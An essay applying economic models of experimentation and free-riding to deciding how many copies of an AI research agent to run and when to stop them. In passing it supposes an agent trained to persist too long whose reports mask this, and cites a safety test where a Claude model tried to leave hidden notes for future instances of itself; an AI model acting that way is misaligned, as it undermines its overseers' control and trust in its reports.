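# Running many copies of one AI research agent: free-riding, shared results and shared error

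## The delegation problem and what copying the agent changes

An AI research agent is a language model that works through a research task over many steps. It writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and picks what to try next, and a person checks on it only occasionally. Economists call the person or organisation that assigns the task and sets its limits the principal. Often neither principal nor agent knows at the start whether the task can succeed at all. Economists have studied this situation for decades under the name of experimentation, and their basic question is how long to keep funding attempts at something that may be impossible. An AI agent complicates the problem because, unlike with a human researcher, the principal can run many copies of it at once. A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same trained weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how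 the model behaves) as every other instance.

Suppose a laboratory suspects that a better choice of training data would let it train its next model for half the money. It gives the idea, which may be worthless, to an agent. Three weeks later, the agent has produced a long record of failed runs and a list of reasonable-sounding variations still to try. The same computing power could have gone into routine work with a dependable return. Somebody has to decide when to stop, and whether one copy of the agent or fifty should work on the idea until then.

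Laboratories already delegate in this way on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads", according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At that level, the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. Soni does not break this figure down by model or project, so it is unclear how many of the agents were copies in the strict sense, or how many worked on the same question as another agent.

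According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. A growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue, so they still decide when to stop.

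### The two-armed bandit

The standard model of this decision is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In a simple version, a player faces a machine with two levers. One pays a known amount. The other may pay more or may pay nothing, and the player can find out only by pulling it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses a version in which several players all face the same unknown, which makes it a natural starting point for copied agents. Its examples are health authorities trying a new drug that is either highly effective or little better than a placebo, and oil companies exploring a new site.

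In the research setting, the known lever is the safe use of a copy's time, an alternative job that yields a payoff of s per unit of time. Laboratories do have such alternatives. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on Astra, its most capable model, to higher-security environments, and in the following week the computing power for reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop, OpenAI reports. If a laboratory can find other work for its processors within a week, every hour spent on a doubtful idea forgoes the payoff from that work.

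The uncertain lever is the risky line, the research direction of unknown value. If the line is good, one copy working on it full-time produces successes at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time, and they bring in an average of g per unit of time. If the line is bad, it always yields 0. Keller and colleagues assume that s lies between 0 and g, since otherwise there would be nothing to decide. The discount rate, r, measures how fast a payoff loses value with delay.

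A bad line of research never succeeds, so a single success, called a breakthrough, shows everyone that the line is good. Work done before a breakthrough, while the line's quality is still unknown, is called experimentation.

Until a breakthrough comes, the principal has only a belief p, the current probability that the line is good. Failure pushes the belief down, and Bayes' rule gives the speed. Let K be the intensity of experimentation, meaning how many copies' worth of work goes into the risky line at a given moment. Over a very short time dt, a good line produces a breakthrough with probability Kλdt and nothing with probability 1 − Kλdt. A bad line produces nothing with probability 1. If nothing happens, the updated belief is therefore

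p(1 − Kλdt) / [1 − p + p(1 − Kλdt)].

The numerator is the probability that the line is good and nothing happened, and the denominator is the probability that nothing happened at all, which simplifies to 1 − pKλdt. Subtract the old belief p, ignore terms of order dt², and the change in belief is

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so a lack of success shifts a belief near 1/2 faster than one near 0 or 1. The rule is simpler in terms of the odds that the line is good, p/(1 − p). Without a breakthrough, these odds are multiplied by e^(−λA), where A is copy-time, the number of copies at work multiplied by the time they spend. Ten copies working for one week therefore move the belief as far as one copy working for ten weeks. Keller and colleagues call copy-time the amount of experimentation, and they show that if no breakthrough comes, it depends only on the starting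 belief and the belief at which work stops.

### One copy, in numbers

This example uses s = 1, g = 2, r = 1 and λ = 1, with a starting belief of 1/2. They were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated them from a real laboratory. With these values, a good line yields twice as much as the safe use, one copy on a good line takes one unit of time on average to reach its breakthrough, and a payoff one unit of time away counts for about 37% of the same payoff today.

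At the start, the risky line has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 2 = 1, the same as the safe use. A principal who cared only about the immediate return would be indifferent between them, and would quit as soon as the belief that the line is good weakened. Continuing past that point is worthwhile because a breakthrough would show that the line is good, and the copy could earn 2 instead of 1 from then on.

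The stopping belief is the point at which this prospect no longer covers the cost. A little more experimentation costs s − gp per unit of time in forgone payoff. It brings a breakthrough at rate λp, and each breakthrough raises the payoff by g − s for ever, which is worth (g − s)/r today. Setting cost equal to benefit,

s − gp = λp(g − s)/r,

and with the example's numbers 1 − 2p = p, so the stopping belief is 1/3. This agrees with the general formula that Keller and colleagues derive, taken for a single player. (With several copies working for one principal the stopping belief is lower.)

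Without a breakthrough, the copy works until the odds that its line is good fall from 1:1 to 1:2. The odds halve when e^(−t) = 1/2, which is at t = ln 2, or about 0.69 units of time. A good line also has a 1/2 probability of yielding nothing in that time, so the principal abandons good lines half the time. Out of a hundred such projects, on average, fifty are bad and all of those end at 0.69. Of the fifty good ones, twenty-five produce a breakthrough and the principal drops the other twenty-five without learning that they were good.

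This is the best that this principal can do, although the record looks poor. Never trying the risky line and staying on it forever both give an average payoff of 1 per unit of time, discounted over the whole future. Working until the belief reaches 1/3 gives 1.125. The extra 0.125 is the value of being able to try the line and then quit, and it depends a good deal on how impatient the principal is. With r = 0.1 instead of 1, the stopping belief falls to 1/12, so the copy works for about 2.4 units of time and the principal loses only one good line in eleven.

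This calculation assumes that the principal knows λ, which is questionable. An agent may fail because the line is bad or because the agent isn't up to the work. OpenAI's later update under the same main title estimates that agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, up from 13% in March. The share varies widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve a model to users. A principal who overrates the agent will treat its failures as stronger evidence against the line than they are. If λ in the example were actually 0.5 rather than 1, the belief after 0.69 units of fruitless work should be 0.41, but the principal would put it at 0.33 and give up because of that error.

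The discussion so far assumes that the principal decides when to stop. In practice the agent has much of the say, since it runs the experiments, writes the progress reports and proposes the next step, and it may lean toward continuing. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, models delegation to an agent who values successes more than the principal does and so prefers more experimentation. A human researcher may prefer to continue because of reputation, attachment to the idea, or the fact that somebody else is paying. An AI agent's reasons would have to come from training. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward that a developer specifies in training to an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every case, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent optimises. A training process could reward finished tasks and give no credit for a well-judged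 decision to quit, and an agent trained that way would probably carry on too long.

Suppose the agent acts as if a good line were worth 3 rather than 2. Its stopping belief is then 1/5, and it works for 1.39 units of time, twice as long as the principal wants. It finds three quarters of the good lines instead of half, but it also spends twice as long on every bad one. The principal's average payoff drops from 1.125 to about 1.094, a loss of a quarter of the gain from experimenting at all. The principal would have trouble detecting this from the outside, because the agent's reports on a bad line look the same as its reports on an unlucky good one.

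### What copying puts in question

The equations allow for many players, but setting K = 50 may not correctly predict what fifty copies will do. Keller and colleagues had companies and health authorities in mind, and copies of one model differ from these in their interests, in what they know, and in how their successes and failures are correlated.

Each player in the model maximises her own payoff. She bears the full cost of her own experiments, but everyone learns from the results, so she is tempted to free-ride by leaving the costly experiments to others. Keller and colleagues also solve a cooperative version, in which the players maximise their joint payoff and the temptation disappears. Copies of one agent have one principal and one budget, and no copy keeps the proceeds of a discovery, which suggests that the cooperative version fits them better. But a training process that scored each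 instance on its own output and its own costs could produce something much closer to separate interests. It is also unsettled whether language models have interests of the kind the theory needs. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models behave consistently with maximising expected utility, but also cite researchers who dispute whether models' preferences are stable. They add that there is little research on whether models hold stable beliefs and how they revise them in the light of data, which matters because every decision in the theory depends on the belief p.

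The model also treats its players as separate sources of information. Each runs her own experiments and everyone sees the results, so all players hold the same belief at every moment. Oil companies could hide a dry well, but in the model they don't. Copies start out with more in common than any two companies because they had the same training. Their beliefs can diverge once they are running, since a copy doesn't learn about another copy's failed runs unless there is some way to share them. The principal can therefore design how information flows, by giving all copies a common log, isolating them, or letting them see only some results. This control may be imperfect, though. Hadfield and Koh describe a safety test in which a Claude model, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

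The derivation of the belief also assumes that breakthroughs are independent once the state of the line is given. To get the probability 1 − Kλdt that a good line yields nothing, Keller and colleagues multiply the players' probabilities of failure, which is valid only if one player's failure on a good line makes another's no more likely. That is a fair approximation for drug trials on different patients, but it may be badly wrong for copies with the same weights, since they are apt to think of the same approaches, try them in a similar order and overlook the same possibility.

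In the running example, suppose two copies each work for 0.69 units of time without success. If their attempts are independent, the odds that the line is good halve twice, to 1 to 4, and the belief falls to 1/5. If the second copy only repeats the first one's work, its failure adds no information and the belief should stay at 1/3. With fifty copies, a principal who assumes independence would put the chance that the line is good at less than one in a quadrillion, but if the copies are perfect duplicates, the correct belief is still 1/3. Real copies presumably fall somewhere between these cases, because random sampling and different instructions lead them to try different things, but exactly where is an empirical question.

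In the model, a success is always genuine because a bad line of research cannot produce one. In practice, an agent can report a breakthrough that is really a bug in its evaluation code. A second copy can check the work, but how useful the check is depends on whether that copy would have made the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh describe a parallel problem in markets where AI agents shop for consumers. The agents' mistakes leave prices undistorted only if each consumer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents all err in the same direction, adding more of them will not correct the price. Similarly, a principal who fears that the copies share a flaw may learn more from one differently trained model, human reviewer or formal test than from another forty-nine copies.

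## Choosing how many copies to run, and when they should stop

Suppose for now that the copies form one team. They all try to maximize the principal's payoff, every copy learns of a success as soon as it happens, and on a good line one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This case is the right place to begin because it gives the best result that N copies could achieve. Real teams will do worse, since self-interested copies might free-ride and copies with a shared blind spot would fail together.

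### All copies or none

The principal must decide how many of its N copies to put on the risky line while the rest earn s elsewhere. Putting K copies on the line gives up K(s − gp) of payoff per unit of time and produces a breakthrough at rate Kλp. Both quantities are proportional to K, so if one copy is worth assigning, all of them are. Keller and colleagues therefore find that the best policy is to keep every copy on the line until the belief falls to a threshold, and then move them all off together.

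The threshold follows from the same comparison as for a single copy, with one change. A breakthrough now lets all N copies switch to a line known to be good, so it raises the team's payoff by N(g − s) for ever. At the stopping belief,

s − gp = λpN(g − s)/r.

Write μ for r/λ, the principal's impatience relative to the speed of discovery. Solving for p gives the formula that Keller and colleagues prove:

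p\*_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

In the running example this is 1/(N + 2). One copy should stop when the belief falls to 1/3, as before, and four copies should continue until it falls to 1/6.

When to stop and how many copies to run are separate decisions that are easy to confuse. The stopping belief determines the amount of experimentation, and the number of copies determines its intensity, or how quickly the team completes it. Starting from even odds that the line is good, the example's team stops when the odds fall to 1 to N + 1, so it uses ln(N + 1) of copy-time if no breakthrough comes. A good line has a 1/(N + 1) probability of yielding nothing in that much work.

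| Copies | Stopping belief | Copy-time if nothing is found | Elapsed time | Chance of abandoning a good line | Average payoff per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 1/5 | 1.267 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 2.40 | 0.24 | 1/11 | 1.358 |
| 50 | 1/52 | 3.93 | 0.08 | 1/51 | 1.453 |

Four copies do more than twice the work of one and still finish sooner. They lose an average of ten of the fifty good lines in a hundred projects, while a single copy loses twenty-five. They also waste more time on each bad line, 1.61 units of copy-time instead of 0.69, but the payoff per copy still rises. The payoff per copy can't exceed 1.5, which is what the principal would get if they knew the quality of every line at the start.

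### How many copies will use the discovery

A larger team should keep working past the point where a single copy would quit. This may seem odd, because the belief depends only on total copy-time, however many copies supply it.

The answer is that N does two jobs in the formula. It counts the copies that look for the discovery, and it also counts the copies that will benefit from it afterwards. Keller and colleagues have no reason to separate the two, since each of their players has her own risky arm to exploit once it proves good. A principal with copies does have a reason. Let N copies search and let M copies later use what they find. One more unit of copy-time still costs s − gp and still brings a breakthrough at rate λp, but the breakthrough is now worth M(g − s)/r. Setting cost equal to benefit gives a stopping belief of

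μs / [M(g − s) + μg],

and N has dropped out. In the example this is 1/(M + 2). A single copy searching on behalf of fifty later users should persist until the belief is 1/52, even though that takes it 3.93 units of time. Fifty copies searching on behalf of one later user should stop at 1/3, which they reach after about 0.014 units.

The rule is easier to remember when written in terms of V, the total value of a breakthrough at the moment it arrives. In the model, V is g/λ, the average payoff from the breakthrough itself, plus M(g − s)/r, the present value of the later gains. The stopping belief is then s/(λV). With the example's numbers, V is 2 + M, so it is 3 for one user and 52 for fifty. If the discovery is likely to become obsolete, the rate of obsolescence should be added to r in the second term. With four users and an obsolescence rate of 1, V is 4 rather than 6, and the team should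 stop at a belief of 1/4 rather than 1/6.

Many discoveries are valuable only the first time they are made. A mathematician needs one proof of a theorem, and a laboratory needs to find a given bug once. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) analyses innovation prizes for such discoveries, such as the million dollars that Netflix offered for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. In the paper's model, the principal gets a fixed value V from the first success and nothing from later ones. If a unit of copy-time costs c, the best policy is to keep every copy working while λpV exceeds c, so the stopping belief is c/(λV) for any number of copies. The paper leaves out discounting, but adding it doesn't change the threshold, because continuing is worth nothing at the stopping belief and so delaying it loses nothing.

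For a one-off discovery, then, extra copies only add speed. With V = 3 and c = 1, the single copy's threshold is 1/3. Any number of copies will together use at most 0.69 units of copy-time and abandon half of the good lines. At the example's discount rate of 1, the project is worth 0.125 to the principal with one copy, 0.145 with four, and 0.153 with an unlimited number. Going from one copy to four therefore gives about 70% of the value that speed can add.

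Confusing the two cases can turn a worthwhile project into a losing one. Suppose the principal has fifty copies and applies the team formula to this one-off discovery because the formula includes N. The copies then keep working until their belief falls to 1/52. They find nearly every good line, but they use up to 3.93 of copy-time pursuing something worth 3, so a project worth 0.15 becomes one that loses 0.93 on average.

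It isn't always clear which kind a real project is. The laboratory hopes to find a better way to choose training data. If the method will suit only its next model, the discovery is one-off and V is the money saved on that model. If the method will suit every later model too, V also includes the savings on those. In both cases, V doesn't depend on how many copies of the agent searched. The team formula fits best when the discovery improves the copies' own work, for example by giving them a faster way to run experiments that they can all adopt.

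### What limits the number of copies

If copy-time costs the same however much the principal buys at once, and results come back instantly, more copies are always at least slightly better because they finish sooner. *The Optimal Level of Experimentation* (Moscarini and Smith, 2001) studies what happens when the first condition fails. A decision maker buys noisy information about a project, choosing at each moment how many observations, n, to buy, and eventually builds or abandons the project. The cost c(n) is strictly convex, meaning that each additional simultaneous observation costs more than the one before. As the convexity disappears, the best plan approaches a single massive experiment at the start. If the decision maker is instead perfectly patient, and keeping the project open has no fixed cost, the best plan approaches taking observations one at a time. Impatience and rising costs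 determine where the sensible number of copies lies between these extremes.

Moscarini and Smith give several reasons for rising costs. One is that a larger effort has to draw on less able researchers, which doesn't apply to copies because they are all equally able. Their other reasons apply more strongly to copies than to people. Researchers who start from the same knowledge at the same time tend to make the same discoveries, and their information is correlated. So even if every copy costs the same to run, each additional piece of independent information costs more.

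Competition for computing power is a further reason. The models treat s as constant, which is reasonable while a project uses a small share of a laboratory's processors, because the first few copies displace the least valuable jobs in the queue. A project that keeps growing will eventually displace work the laboratory badly wants done, perhaps including the training run that the discovery was meant to improve.

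Moscarini and Smith find that, when costs are convex, the best number of simultaneous observations, n, rises with the value of the project. If the cost is n², the optimal n is √(rv), where r is the discount rate and v is the current value of continuing, so a project worth four times as much should get only twice as many observations. The number should also grow as the evidence becomes more favourable, because an impatient decision maker puts off the most expensive work until a decision is near. They give the example of drug trials, which regulators require to run in three phases of increasing size.

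This seems to contradict the all-or-none rule, under which the whole team works from the first day. The difference comes mostly from costs and partly from the kind of news that research produces. In Keller and colleagues' model, the only good news is a breakthrough, so belief that the idea will work can only fall until the matter is settled. In Moscarini and Smith's model, good and bad news accumulate in small amounts. Much machine-learning research looks like the second case, because a method that helps a little on a small model is some evidence that it will help on a large one. For work like that, I would start with a few copies and add more as partial results come in. There is less reason to start with only a few for a proof that will either work or not.

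A researcher can also move copies to a rival idea instead of taking them off the problem. Francetich (2018), in *Efficient multi-agent experimentation and multi-choice bandits*, imagines a treasure buried on one of two islands, and shows that an explorer's choice between one expedition and two is mathematically the same as a planner's choice of how many agents should experiment. Failure on one island makes the treasure more likely to be on the other. If expeditions are cheap enough or the explorer is patient enough, she starts with the more likely island and, after enough failure, sends a second expedition to the other without recalling the first. A researcher who can't tell whether a conjecture is true could similarly have some copies look for a proof and others for a counterexample.

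### Experiments that have to wait for results

The other condition was that results come back instantly. In the continuous-time models, a team stops the moment one member succeeds, so parallel work wastes nothing. Real experiments take time, so a laboratory that launches forty training runs together pays for all forty, even if the third one contains the answer.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, work out the trade-off between running fewer tests and finishing sooner for a designer who has a list of candidates, exactly one of which is right. Each test has a cost, and each round adds a cost of delay, however many tests it contains. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, a test costs 1 and a round of waiting costs 10. Testing them all at once costs 110. Testing them one by one takes about half as many tests on average, but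 many more rounds, so the expected cost is about 555. The best plan is to test 40 candidates, then 30, then 20, then 10, stopping after the round that contains the right one. This takes 65 tests and two rounds on average, for an expected cost of 85.

A moderate amount of batching can therefore capture most of the speed while leaving some chance to stop early. The best number of rounds grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates and depends on the ratio of the cost of a test to the cost of waiting. Larger batches make sense when tests become cheaper, but smaller ones make sense when tests become faster. If the delay cost in this example fell from 10 to 1, the best plan would have thirteen rounds instead of four. A laboratory that gets faster processors might therefore want fewer copies on a problem. Loch and colleagues also find that unreliable tests favour parallel work,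 because there is less to learn from one result before starting the next test.

*Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models* (Hu and Zou, 2025) changes the bandit model by making a team wait until the end of each period to revise its plan. If n copies work on a good line for a full period, the probability of a breakthrough is 1 − e^(−λn). With λ = 1 that is 63% for one copy, 86% for two and 98% for four, so the third and fourth copies together add only 12 percentage points. A second success in the same period adds no information. The all-or-none rule no longer holds, because it can be best to give the risky line only part of the team's time. Without a breakthrough, that part shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, whereas the continuous-time team would stop abruptly. Hu and Zou also find that each member's incentive to experiment is strongest at an intermediate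 team size.

### What agent systems show about parallel work

Experiments with AI agents mostly favour some parallelism over one very long run. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a comparison at equal cost on a graph-classification task. Extending one agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its mean score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while a team of two agents working 6 hours each, on two different approaches, raised it by 5.4 points. Doubling the cost was worthwhile at that budget only if the mean rose by at least about 3.4 points.

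*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the performance of a research agent that runs several subagents. Performance depends on the logarithm of running time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of subagents, so increasing one helps little when the other is small. The best number of subagents grows with the square root of the budget in processor-hours, so doubling the budget means running about 1.4 times as many subagents for about 1.4 times as long. The curve is fitted to one system, and the constants will differ elsewhere, but splitting a budget increase this way is a more plausible default than putting it all into either copies or time.

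Parallel work does badly when each step depends on the one before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding the total computing budget constant. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, the best team beat a single agent by 80.8%. On a planning task whose steps had to follow in order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The 45% is a rough figure, because the paper's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

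These teams mostly divided a task among their agents, which requires communication. Copies that each attempt the whole problem need less coordination, so Kim and colleagues' worst figures probably overstate the danger for them. However, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent rises with team size at first, then suffers as coordination overhead grows. Some of a larger team's effort may also go into duplicated experiments.

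A single agent can also run experiments in parallel. SkyPilot, whose software manages computing jobs, gave one coding agent 16 processors for an automated research task. The agent reached the same best result nine times faster than with one processor, but used about 78% more processor-time in total. SkyPilot says the agent also searched differently, testing 10 to 13 combinations of settings per wave and catching interactions that changing one setting at a time would miss. This is a vendor's account of its own product. In contrast, *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that agents able to launch several training runs at once spent their time debugging the coordination and did worse than agents working in sequence. In one trial, the agent launched three jobs, got back empty logs, and ended with a score of zero. I suspect such failures will fade as agents get better at handling these tools, but the loss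 from steps that depend on one another will remain.

Parallel and serial work can alternate within one budget. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) starts four agents from empty workspaces, keeps the one with the best score and lets it continue alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the surviving agent branches into several short explorations, each with about 6% of the budget, and only the best is kept. These rounds are similar to Loch and colleagues', except that each later round builds on the winner of the last one.

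### A procedure for the principal

An operator can start by estimating V, the value of a breakthrough on the day it arrives. V includes every later use of the breakthrough but does not depend on how many copies looked for it. The operator then sets the stopping belief at c/(λV), where c is what a unit of copy-time would earn elsewhere, and converts it into a budget of copy-time. The operator chooses the number of copies last, adding them as long as the extra speed is worth more than the extra cost.

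In the one-off example, V = 3 and c = 1, so the stopping belief is 1/3 and the budget is 0.69. Suppose each additional copy costs 0.002 to set up and supervise. Through speed, a second copy adds 0.013 to the project's value, a third 0.005, a fourth 0.0025 and a fifth 0.0015, so the principal should run four copies and stop them after 0.17 units of time. If fifty copies could use the discovery, V would be 52 and the budget 3.93. A delay would then hold up much larger gains, so the same test would justify nearly a hundred copies.

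Both answers assume that results arrive continuously. If an experiment takes 0.17 units of time, the four copies in the one-off case will use up the whole budget in one batch, so the principal can't save any of it by stopping after an early success. Two copies working in two rounds would take twice as long, but the second round could build on the first, and the principal could cancel it if the first succeeded.

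## Judging whether the copies will free-ride on one another

Four copies will work as a team until their belief falls to 1/6 only if every copy cares about the total payoff. Suppose instead that each copy cares only about its own payoff, though it still sees every result the other three obtain. In this game, the main subject of Keller and colleagues' paper, the players do much less research than a team would, and for some beliefs four of them together do less than one would do alone.

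### The whole cost for a share of the benefit

At belief p, a copy that experiments gives up s − gp per unit of time. A breakthrough would help all four copies, but a self-interested copy counts only its own gain. The team stops at a belief of 1/6 because the experimenting copy then gives up 2/3, which equals the expected gain to all four together. The copy's own expected gain is only 1/6, a quarter of what it gives up, so a self-interested copy would have stopped long before.

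A copy's willingness to work also depends on how many others are working. Write K′ for the number of other copies on the line and u for the average payoff that the copy expects from now on. Keller and colleagues show that it prefers to experiment only if

u > s + K′(s − gp).

At a belief of 0.4, a copy that experiments gives up 0.2 per unit of time compared with safe work. If the other three copies are all experimenting, the fourth will join them only if it expects a payoff above 1.6. No copy can expect that much, because even one that learned the truth about the line today would average only 1.4. The fourth copy therefore does safe work and waits for the others' results. If the other three have stopped for good, the threshold falls to 1, and the fourth experiments because it can expect 1.025 by doing so alone. So at this belief, the four copies can't all experiment, and they can't all do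 safe work either.

They can settle on something in between. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only her own. Keller and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy and act only on the current belief. Over a middle range of beliefs, each copy divides its time so that the others are indifferent between working and waiting. With N copies, the share of its time that each one gives to the line is

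k = (W − s) / [(N − 1)(s − gp)],

where W is a copy's expected payoff at that belief. In the running example, W = 3p − (1 − p) ln[2p/(1 − p)]. At a belief of 0.4 this comes to 1.027, so each of the four copies gives the line 0.027/0.6, or about 4.6% of its time. They work on it full-time only while the belief is above 0.48.

At a belief of 0.4, the four copies together supply 0.18 of one copy's work, while a single copy with nobody to rely on would supply a full unit. The total falls slightly as copies are added, from 0.27 with two copies to 0.14 with fifty. Starting from even odds, four self-interested copies need about 0.61 units of time to bring the belief down to 0.4, whereas one copy alone needs 0.41 and four working as a team need 0.10. The self-interested copies then slow down sharply. They take about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.36, and the belief approaches 1/3 but never reaches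 it.

That limit of 1/3 is the belief at which a single copy working alone would stop, and it is the same for any number of copies. Near the end, the others contribute almost nothing, so each copy weighs the time it would spend against its own gain, as it would if it were alone. However long they go on, the four copies together never use more than 0.69 units of copy-time, compared with 1.61 for the team, so they miss half of the good lines while the team misses a fifth.

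### Taking turns

It would be odd for four copies to each spend 4.6% of their time on a problem, but Keller and colleagues also find equilibria in which each player, at any moment, works on the line full time or not at all. Suppose the running example has two copies, A and B. In the most unequal equilibrium of this sort, both work until the belief falls to 0.458. B then continues alone while A does safe work. At 0.436 they swap, and A works alone until the belief reaches 1/3. The pair finishes in 0.61 units of time, compared with 0.69 for one copy, but uses the same 0.69 units of copy-time in total. Whichever copy works last has no reason to do more work than it would alone.

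A simpler arrangement, in which A works down to 1/3 while B stops at some higher belief and watches from then on, cannot be an equilibrium. Each would be using a cut-off strategy, working above a certain belief and stopping below it. A lone copy should use one, but Keller and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the players cannot all do so. B would get A's information without working, so B's expected payoff would be higher than A's. By the inequality above, a higher expected payoff makes a player more willing to work. Just above 0.436, B would rather work whatever A does, and once B is working, A would rather watch. So the two have to swap roles at least once.

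Swapping more often spreads the burden of experimenting more evenly. Both copies then keep working for longer, and the pair gets the same information sooner. In principle, the copies could come close to the team's amount of experimentation by taking an endless series of ever shorter turns. No copy has a last turn, and if one skips its turn, the belief stays too high for the next copy's turn to begin. But this is slow, because only one copy works at a time. The scheme also depends on continuous time. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that it has no equivalent when players act at separate moments, as copies do when they launch jobs and wait for results.

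Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) study two players with different safe payoffs and find an equilibrium in cut-off strategies if and only if the difference is large enough. The player with the better safe option experiments less. A principal could therefore get one copy to experiment more by giving it a lower safe payoff. A copy that earned only 0.5 for safe work would keep experimenting alone until the belief fell to 1/7, which is below even the belief at which the four-copy team would stop.

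### When partial successes keep others working

In all these equilibria, one success settles the question. Much research doesn't work like that, which changes the incentives. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) traces the literature to Bolton and Harris (1999), in whose model players see noisy payoffs that move their beliefs up and down by small amounts. Those players free-ride too, but there is also an encouragement effect, where a player works harder now because she expects others to experiment later.

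Keller and colleagues give two conditions for this effect. A player's work today must make others more likely to experiment in future, and their future experiments must be useful to her. If breakthroughs are conclusive, she can bring the others back only by having one, and after that she has nothing left to learn from them. If successes are only partial, she can still learn from the others after they return. Suppose a copy finds that the new way of choosing training data helps a little on a small model. The other copies return to this line of research to test the method on larger models, and the first copy learns from their results. The prospect of that help can make it worthwhile for a copy to continue even when its confidence in the line is so low that it would stop if it were working alone.

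Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, allow a bad line to produce an occasional success, so no single success proves that a line is good. They find the encouragement effect in every equilibrium in which players act only on the current belief. Players still free-ride in these equilibria, and they still cannot all use cut-offs. The encouragement effect depends on impatience, since it disappears in the undiscounted games of Keller and Rady's later paper. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, find that keeping outcomes private never reduces the amount of experimentation.

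### Punishing a shirker

The assumption that players act only on the current belief rules out punishing a player who shirks. A player at a given belief must act the same way however the group got there, even if another player left all the work to her. Hörner, Klein and Rady remove this restriction and let players respond to what others have done, so if one player shirks, the rest can stop experimenting for good.

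Suppose a copy's belief is just above the level at which the team would stop. If the copy shirks, the other copies stop too, and it loses the information from all four copies' experiments, not only its own. If it works, it has to run one experiment itself. The team makes the same comparison, so the copy now has a reason to do what is best for the team.

However, the threat works only if the others would still carry it out after good news. When evidence is gradual, good news is about as likely as bad and raises the belief only slightly, so the others can still carry out their threat, and the shirker can do no better than stop with them. Hörner and colleagues prove that in this case the players need not lose anything to free-riding. After a conclusive breakthrough, the others won't punish the shirker by stopping, because everybody then wants to work on the line. If no breakthrough comes, stopping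 is no punishment, because the players were about to stop anyway. When successes are informative but not conclusive, the players can overcome free-riding entirely if each success raises the belief only a little, and partly if it raises the belief a lot.

Even with conclusive breakthroughs, the players can avoid slowing to a crawl. In the best equilibrium, they all work at full speed until their belief reaches the level at which a player working alone would stop, and then they stop together. The table applies the results to the running example, starting from even odds.

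| Arrangement | Stopping belief | Time to reach a belief of 0.4 | Chance of missing a good line | Average payoff per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1/3 | 0.41 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| Four self-interested copies, same strategy, acting only on the belief | approaches 1/3 | 0.61 | 1/2 | 1.152 |
| Four self-interested copies, best equilibrium | 1/3 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 1.210 |
| Four copies as a team | 1/6 | 0.10 | 1/5 | 1.267 |

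Moving from one copy to a team of four adds 0.142 to the average payoff. Self-interested copies that act only on the belief get about a fifth of that gain, and those in the best equilibrium get about three fifths. So a good part of the loss from free-riding comes from slowness, and the copies can recover it without any change to their objectives. But the results of Hörner and colleagues hold only when players can revise their choices at short intervals, so they don't apply to a copy that commits to a two-week training run.

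### What people did in the laboratory

The theory allows anything from near-idleness to near-efficiency, so it helps to know how people actually play. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people play the game of Keller and colleagues in groups of two and three, choosing between a safe and a risky option and seeing new information every second. In the strategic treatment, the risky option had the same quality for every member of a group, so each could learn from the others' results. In the control treatment, each member's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so members could learn nothing from one another.

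The comparison tests the best equilibrium directly, because players in that equilibrium use the same cut-off as a person playing alone. If people played it, they would learn faster in the strategic treatment but otherwise behave the same way. Instead, they experimented less on average when they could learn from others, and significantly less over the range of beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding. They also switched between the two options much more often and used cut-offs much less. Groups spent more of the time with exactly one member experimenting, whom Hoelzemann and Klein call a lonely pioneer.

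People earned more in the strategic treatment, so they evidently used one another's results. "Bandits in the lab" concludes that their behaviour resembles turn-taking more than the best equilibrium. The differences between treatments were larger in pairs than in groups of three. The *Supplement to "Bandits in the lab"* examines each of the six games separately. The random outcomes of these games had been simulated beforehand, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between treatments to behaviour rather than luck.

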